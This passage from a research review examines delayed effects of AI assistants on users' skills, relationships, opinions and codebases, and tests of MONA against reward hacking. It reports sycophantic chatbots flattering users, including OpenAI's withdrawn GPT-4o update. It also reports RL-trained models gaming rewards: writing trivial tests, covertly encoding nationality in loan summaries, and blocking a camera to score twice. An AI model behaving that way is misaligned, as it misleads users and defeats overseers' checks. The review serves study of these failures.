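However, people chose these habits themselves, so differences in their results may reflect the people more than the assistant's effect on them. In the same experiment, 37 people had access to the assistant but said they hadn't used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. Both groups had worked without AI, so the gap probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use an available assistant. The short test at the start had shown no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

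*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, randomized how much AI help cost but let participants decide whether to ask for it. When they later worked without AI, participants who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This difference may not be an effect of the help, because people who found the puzzles difficult had more reason to ask for it.

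A trial can randomize the kind of help people get from an AI system. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students practiced math with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students through the work did less harm, so how the assistant helps matters as well as whether it is available.

### Flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They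 also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In a companion experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and a single AI response to it. The effects were two to three times as large, which suggests that imagined conflicts exaggerate the effect in real ones. Cheng and colleagues later published a version of the work in *Science* (2026) with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that one conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. The experiments measured intentions that people reported right after talking to the chatbot or reading its response, which may not match what they later do.

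In the hypothetical experiment, the response without flattery said the user was wrong, so part of the difference may come from criticism changing people's minds rather than from flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects by using a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

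Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their close friends and family. Their preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). Their satisfaction with their real social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20).

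Several other outcomes did not differ significantly from those in the neutral group, including the time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, and their intellectual humility. The trial may also overstate the effects of everyday use, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or wanting to end a friendship.

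In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied warmth instead of agreement. They created five versions of the model Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very friendly, using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They assigned each of 2,028 adults in Britain to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

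Participants rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with a warm version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points stronger. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on that intention a month later. The moderately warm version generally had the strongest effects, and people liked the warmest one less.

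Using a warm version instead of a cold one did not measurably change people's emotional or social health. The estimated differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. The ranges of uncertainty exclude effects larger than about 0.1, so any average effect over the four weeks was probably small. However, about 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern.

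Both longer trials measured people repeatedly, so they provide some evidence on whether effects accumulate, but the results are mixed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the preference for a sycophantic chatbot's advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling that the chatbot understood the user increased. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a similar feeling declined by 1.7 points per week across the versions. The two teams used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the opposite trends. Sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points per week on average, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it could be a reaction to the end of the study instead of drift.

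### Advice and repeated use

One conversation can influence what people do weeks later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and questioned them again after two to three weeks. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of a comparison group that had chatted about hobbies.

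The personal conversations left people feeling slightly worse than the chats about hobbies did, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Recovery in mood doesn't mean that everything has returned to normal, because the results of an action, such as quitting a job, can outlast the mood.

This trial tests whether late effects exist and provides little evidence that they are harmful. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, which is more worrying because it suggests that they may not be much more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences. But both groups talked to an AI, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have treated a friend's advice differently.

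Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether a chatbot has stronger effects when it knows its user. For five days, 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the user's answers to a long survey, or one that knew nothing about them. Over the five days, participants changed their views of how competent, useful and close to them the chatbot was, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalization. But every participant used a chatbot, so "exposure" here includes everything else that happened over those days, such as answering the same questions after every session. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could easily miss effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

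*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) is a four-week randomized trial that compares different ways of talking to a chatbot and different topics of conversation. It measures loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. A trial like this can randomize the chatbot, but participants still choose how much to talk to it. According to the paper, loneliness is both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use, so even if heavy users are lonelier, we can't tell from that whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

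### Availability, style and training horizon

The trials differ in what they compared and how long they followed people:

| Trial | Time with the AI | Last measurement | What differed between groups | Claim it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | up to 35 minutes | right afterwards | access to AI | late effects exist |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 minutes at most | right afterwards | access to AI | late effects exist |
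| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | one conversation | right afterwards | style | effects are harmful |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | 2–3 weeks later | topic and instructions | late effects exist |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | last day | personalization | effects add up |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | end of trial | style and access | effects add up |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | end of trial | warmth, topic and memory | effects add up |

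None of these trials varies the training horizon. Ibrahim and colleagues gave one model different instructions, and Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of one model. Within each trial, every group used the same underlying model, so training can't explain why the groups differed.

The trials do provide evidence for two steps in the argument about horizons. First, people's immediate judgments favor certain styles. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies higher, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Second, these styles have later effects, as in the three- and four-week trials. Training that rewards immediate judgments should therefore favor these styles and produce their later effects too. In theory, this correlation between reward and side effect gives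 drift its direction, and the experiments suggest that it exists for flattery and warmth.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. They also found that relationship-seeking rose steadily across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, by about one point per year on a ten-point scale. This trend is consistent with developers training on immediate ratings, but also with companies deciding that friendly products sell. Denton and colleagues blame short-horizon feedback for many long-run harms, but say it isn't the only cause, and that long-run outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behavior because so much else influences people's lives.

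A longer horizon might not change the outcome much in this case. In the twentieth conversation, participants still rated the warm versions 4 points more engaging. A developer who waited a month for the ratings would have less reason to make the chatbot warm, but still some. If the developer instead used people's intention to come back, the warm versions would score higher after a month because of the attachment they had created. What the training signal measures may therefore matter more than when it is measured.

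Experiments on people can compare the effects of models that were trained differently. Akbulut and colleagues describe one such study of political persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the kind of further training a model had received affected its persuasiveness more than personalization did. To isolate the effect of the training horizon, an experiment would have to keep the starting model and the amount of training the same and vary only how long after the conversation the training signal comes.

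Researchers could separate late effects from effects that nobody measures by training four assistants. They would collect conversations with students and record each student's rating and score on a test without AI, both that day and a month later. They would then train one assistant on each of the four measurements.

| | Signal from the same day | Signal from a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Student's rating | A | B |
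| Unaided test score | C | D |

Randomly assigning new students to the assistants would show what each kind of training does. If B's students end up with better skills than A's, a longer horizon helps even when the signal is still a rating. If C's students do as well as D's, the delay hardly matters as long as someone measures the skill. A fifth group with no assistant would show the effect of having one available.

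### Why a few weeks can't show where an effect is heading

Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would intensify or level off over months or years. Three invented paths for an effect, measured as d, show why their data can't decide this:

| Path | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 12 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Keeps growing | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 1.19 |
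| Reverses | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

With about 340 people in each group, as in that trial, the margin of error is about ±0.15. The paths never differ by more than 0.03 during the first three weeks, and a trial would need about 17,000 people per group to detect a difference that small reliably. By week 12, about 550 per group would be enough to distinguish levelling off from the other two paths. Measuring the same people repeatedly would lower both numbers, but running the trial longer would still be far cheaper than recruiting more people.

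All three paths have plausible causes. People might get used to flattery, so that the effect levels off. They might tire of it and come to value a friend who argues with them. Or the effect might compound. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting answers within seconds, working alone feels harder, which makes them more likely to ask for help the next time. Their 15-minute sessions were too short to test this loop.

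A trial that could distinguish between the paths would last at least a year and test people's skills and relationships several times without the assistant present. Researchers would also take the assistant away from some participants at random dates and keep testing them, to measure how quickly they recover and whether people who have used it longer recover more slowly. Everyone would need to keep the same version of the model throughout, because an update could also change the results.

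A year-long trial would be difficult to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. Few people would avoid AI for a year. Comparing two assistants, or paying people to give up AI for one kind of task, might be more realistic. Dropout is another problem. About 16% of participants with a chatbot didn't finish Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. If people kept leaving at that rate, only one in twenty would remain after a year, and they would probably be the ones who liked the chatbot.

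Randomly assigning individuals to use AI or not would miss the effects that people have on one another. If AI leads programmers to post fewer public explanations, the comparison group finds fewer explanations too, and the difference between the groups understates the loss. Researchers could assign whole schools or companies instead, but they would need many of them, and some kinds of knowledge are shared well beyond a single company.

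## Observations of deployed systems over months and years

The chatbot trials ran for four weeks at most. Recommender systems have chosen what people see for more than a decade, and chatbots have had a mass audience since late 2022, so records of ordinary use can show effects that take longer to appear. These records are harder to interpret than trials because people choose which systems they use, companies change the systems without notice, and researchers often have no comparable group of non-users.

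### Political opinions and social media feeds

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks that summer. Nearly 5,000 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so some people switched to the algorithm, others switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had.

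As far as outsiders can tell, the feed had a short horizon. X had published much of its ranking code a few months earlier. The code scored each post by how likely the user was to react to it, for instance by liking it, replying to it or spending at least two minutes in the conversation below it. X also periodically adjusted the weights of these reactions to improve what it called platform metrics. These adjustments form an outer loop with an unknown horizon.

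The four groups ended the experiment with these averages:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative toward Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
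| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no detectable effect, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or their hostility toward the other party.

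Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the first exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects. They suggest that people discover new accounts through it, especially those of conservative activists, and keep following them after they turn it off. They found that the chronological feed would show people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would show people who had never switched.

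This is indirect evidence of persistence. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, and there was no later survey. The conclusion depends on comparing two groups of users, and those on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, were older, and more often had a college degree. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. A direct test would return the newly exposed users to the chronological feed and survey them again six months later.

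In the table, the shift in opinions also appears to happen within weeks and then level off. After seven weeks with the algorithm, new users held roughly the same opinions as people who had been using it all along. If the feed had kept pushing opinions in one direction for years, its long-standing users should have been much further in that direction, unless they started out considerably more liberal.

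It is unclear why the shift was conservative. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts 3% more common, and posts from news organizations 58% less common. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the political slant could be a by-product of ranking by expected reactions. An earlier study found that the algorithm favored right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues think the effects may also depend on the owner's preferences, and a slant the owner wanted would not be a side effect.

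Earlier experiments had suggested that feeds hardly affect opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but their attitudes and polarization didn't measurably change. Less is public about the time horizon these feeds were optimized for.

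The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. Its result is equally consistent with a feed that never influenced anyone and one whose influence had already set in and didn't fade. The platforms also differ, so Facebook's feed may have had less effect. Leaving a platform seems to do more than changing the feed, which would make sense if the influence comes from followed accounts, since people who leave lose those too. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 found fewer net votes for Trump among people who deactivated, though the result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

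### Loss of agency in conversations with Claude

Companies that run chatbots can look for effects in users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person to have lost agency in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such a loss. They rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

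| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Actions | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in many areas of life |

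One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

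In a smaller number of conversations, the potential loss seems to have occurred. In 0.048%, users adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they did something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a partner an AI-written message they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

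The definition excludes most loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS hasn't lost agency in their sense. Their figures also wouldn't include the woman whose Spanish is fading, unless she needed the language to understand her situation or act on her values.

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a second sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People brought up high-risk topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released two new models in May, but the increase took several months, so the researchers doubt that the release alone explains it. Users may have become more willing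 to confide in Claude, or different users may have started rating conversations. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, people have less reason to give a coding answer a thumbs-down, so personal conversations make up more of the sample.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential above average on all three scales. They also rated conversations above average when they had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. They rated conversations well below average when they had acted against their values, so ratings do reflect some harm if users feel regret before the conversation ends.

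This supports the concern that training on immediate approval favors replies that weaken people's agency, but a further test gives less support. Developers often train a preference model to predict which reply people would prefer, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgment. This preference model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the pull of approval. Training on raw user ratings might still encourage such replies.

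### Doctors who worked with AI

The decline in doctors' unaided tumor detection mentioned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the three months before four centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen with the three months after. Once the centers had the software, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. In examinations without it, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

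The study covers 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the number of colonoscopies at the centers also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and hurried or tired doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found alone a few months earlier. Since this kind of software usually increases detection, something other than lost skill probably contributed to the decline.

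In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year as they used AI at work. As Denton and colleagues summarize it, the specialists became more productive at first while their expertise gradually eroded. A year is long enough to observe a slow change, but caseloads, staff and software can change in that time too. People who worry about losing their skills may notice lapses they would once have ignored. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test similar specialists with and without AI at the start and end of the year.

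Neither study provides much evidence about training horizons. Software that marks growths learns from labeled images. Judging it by later results might not prevent doctors' skills from declining, because a hospital that counted only the tumors it found might prefer better software to more skilled doctors.

### Code that remains after the task ends

Software is a good place to look for delayed side effects because projects keep a record of every change. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests is scored at the end of the task, but people may have to work with its code for years.

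*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The average developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

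The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is strong evidence against a sudden drop in quality at that company. However, He and colleagues note that both measures cover a short period and can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

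Meanwhile, people examined less of the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A manager who tracked only output and reversals would have missed this. The shift may do no harm if the automated reviewers are good, but fewer people know what the code does.

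Other studies compare AI-written and human-written code in the same public projects. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed about 650,000 lines of code for at least five months. Developers didn't change code from AI agents sooner than human code, and they changed it somewhat later in the analysis that counted every pull request equally. Developers may leave code alone because it is good or because they don't understand it well enough to change it.

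According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), none of five coding agents created more maintenance work per line than human developers over 90 days. Reversal rates varied more between agents. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by an agent called Devin about 1.3 times as often.

Studies that count only bug fixes are less favorable to AI. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of agents' pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, and that the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines after 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. The gap appeared almost immediately after the code entered the project and then persisted. This suggests that the agents' code contained more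 mistakes from the start, which is a different problem from code becoming steadily harder to maintain.

These results don't necessarily conflict, since most changes to code aren't bug fixes. But even a modest difference per line matters more when output grows. At the rates after 180 days, 27 of 1,000 human-written lines would need a bug fix. If a team switched to agents and produced 2,000 lines, 80 would need one. Agents wrote close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines.

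Whether problems accumulate also depends on how many of them developers remove. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on about 300,000 AI-written changes and found 484,000 problems, most of them minor matters of style and structure. By the time of the study, 22.7% of the problems they could trace were still there. The figure was almost the same for problems over nine months old (22.8%) as for those under three months old (21.3%), which suggests that developers tend to leave problems they don't fix early. The number of remaining problems passed 100,000, largely because AI was writing more code. AI-written changes removed slightly more of the minor problems than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

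The clearest sign of problems that build up over time comes from older tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 public projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers estimate that these problems then slowed the projects down. At the software company, by contrast, developers' output kept growing as they used AI more. Better models could explain the difference, as could the company's money and staff.

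*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers, tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to take over. Participants who extended other people's code were about equally fast whether or not it had been written with AI, and they produced code of similar quality. The experiment couldn't test what happens after thousands of AI-written changes to the same project.

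The evidence counts against the idea that AI-written code is generally harder to maintain. The extra bug fixes are a real drawback, but they appear early enough for a developer to include them in training. Evidence on slower decline is thin. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of research, finds that studies often infer maintainability from properties of the code instead of measuring later maintenance work. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), Coppola, Esposito and colleagues plan to have agents redo old repairs in established projects and compare how problems accumulate over successive releases, but have no results yet.

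### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

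The checks before release didn't stop the update. Standard tests looked good, and a small user trial, which was an outer loop, favored the flattering model because users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

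This is probably the best-documented case in which short-run signals made a widely used assistant worse. It was corrected quickly for three reasons. The flattery was visible in single replies, so users could recognize it and post examples. It appeared suddenly in a product that many of them used every day, so they could easily compare it with the previous week's version. And restoring the old model removed the problem.

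A slow effect would lack most of these advantages. Suppose an update made users slightly less willing to make decisions alone, and the change took a year to become noticeable. No single reply would look wrong. By the time anyone noticed, the company would have released several more updates, and users would have changed jobs, moved house and tried other chatbots, so there would be no obvious way to trace the change to a particular date or version. Restoring the old model would remove the cause but would not restore users' confidence.

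User complaints are also an unreliable guide to long-run harm. *Position* points out that users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and again when a later version seemed cold. Both complaints concern how a reply feels, and a company can't tell from them which version leaves people better off after a year.

### Causes that are hard to separate

When a harmful pattern becomes more common among an assistant's users, the same people may be changing, different people may have arrived, or the company may have changed the model. Only the first would be drift in individuals. Sharma and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from the other two because they examined each conversation separately. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones to look back a year. The limit protects users' privacy but makes slow changes in those users harder to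 detect.

The effect of the training horizon is even harder to isolate. A new model usually differs from the old one in its data, abilities and style as well as its training horizon, so a change in users after its release can't be traced to the horizon.

Comparison groups are disappearing too. At the company that doubled its output, only 36 developers worked without AI at any point after the release of one leading model in February 2026. People who still avoid AI probably differ from AI users in many other ways, so they are a poor guide to what those users would have been like without it.

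Some slow effects seem to go unmeasured. Nobody appears to be testing regular chatbot users every year to see what they can still do alone, or checking whether developers understand their company's code less well as they review less of it. Effects on society as a whole are even harder to measure. The Polish study was possible because clinics already recorded how often doctors found adenomas. Few other occupations keep a comparable record of what people can do unaided, and it is too late to collect a pre-AI baseline in occupations that already use AI.

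## Tests of methods meant to prevent long-run side effects

No method for preventing slow side effects seems to have been tested on real people for long enough to show whether it works. Most of the proposed methods come from research on reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would reject. Researchers have tested some of these methods on puzzles or simulated users, and have only proved theorems about others. In simulations of recommender systems, removing the incentive to control users' tastes slowed the drift in those tastes, and penalizing shifts in taste reduced it. Both methods needed an estimate of how the simulated users' tastes would have developed otherwise.

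### Foresight in the supervisor

Under purely myopic training, neither the system nor the reward takes the future into account. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives that job to an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The system takes an action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward, r₁, for anything the action has already achieved.
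3. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be later and gives an approval reward, r₂, without waiting to see what happens.
4. Training makes actions with a high r₁ + r₂ more likely and ignores all rewards for later actions.

The system can still learn long plans, but only if their early steps look sensible to the overseer. If a step is useful only for a trick that the overseer doesn't understand, the overseer gives it no extra approval, and training never rewards the step for its later payoff.

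Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. For example, the model might test that an empty list gives zero, then write a program that always returns zero. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA earned a lower measured reward but produced better code.

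The second environment involved invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in its summaries, apparently through their tone. One summary described a Welsh teacher's finances fairly favorably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the new summary emphasized how little money was left over. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality made no difference.

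In the third environment, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then scoring twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the first two rows of this table from data that the MONA team had released, and added the third:

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
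|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Exact approval comes from a formula that already encodes the right way to play. A real overseer has no such formula, so Heath trained two models to predict whether an action would lead to intended behavior or to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The agent neither behaved as intended nor cheated in 88% of cases. It may have learned too little, since this run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely finishes anything also has few chances to cheat, so the 0% cheating rate in the last row is less reassuring than the 0% above it.

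These are good results against reward hacking, but none of the three environments contains a slow side effect that earns no reward. In each, the bad plan earns reward at a later step, and MONA prevents it by ignoring that reward. An assistant that writes a woman's emails to Seville earns no reward from the decline of her Spanish, so MONA has no later reward to ignore. The tests mainly support the myopic part of MONA, but preventing a side effect that training doesn't reward requires the other part, the overseer's forecast.

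There is less evidence on the forecast. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. This made the myopic agent less reliable at the task, but a somewhat longer training horizon could make up for it without leading to cheating. Random errors are a mild test, because an overseer who has never thought about language skills makes the same error every time.

Current chatbots also show that a short horizon and a human judge aren't enough to prevent side effects. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's developers, says that common chatbot training is in a sense already MONA, since it optimizes single responses for people's approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix flattery, because a flattering reply needs only one step to win approval. To address side effects, MONA could add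 an instruction for judges to consider the long run, but nobody has tested whether judges who receive one produce an assistant that leaves people more capable.

### What foresight costs

A system trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than one trained on the whole sequence. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had trouble learning it.

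Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates how much performance MONA gives up, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognize a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner makes the same point about research proposals and expects that MONA could produce systems well beyond human ability. Filan suggests training a Go program on the judgments of a decent amateur to see how far the program surpasses the amateur. Go has an undisputed winner, so this would measure the lost performance directly.

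Designers also have to choose how much a system does before the overseer judges it. Lindner's rule is to take the longest step in which the system couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For instance, someone might evaluate an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its result after a day. The rule makes sense for sudden harm but doesn't help with slow harm, since no single email does the woman much damage, whether the step is one sentence or the whole email.

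Lindner acknowledges that the project didn't achieve really realistic demonstrations, partly because language models were worse at long tasks when it began.

### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

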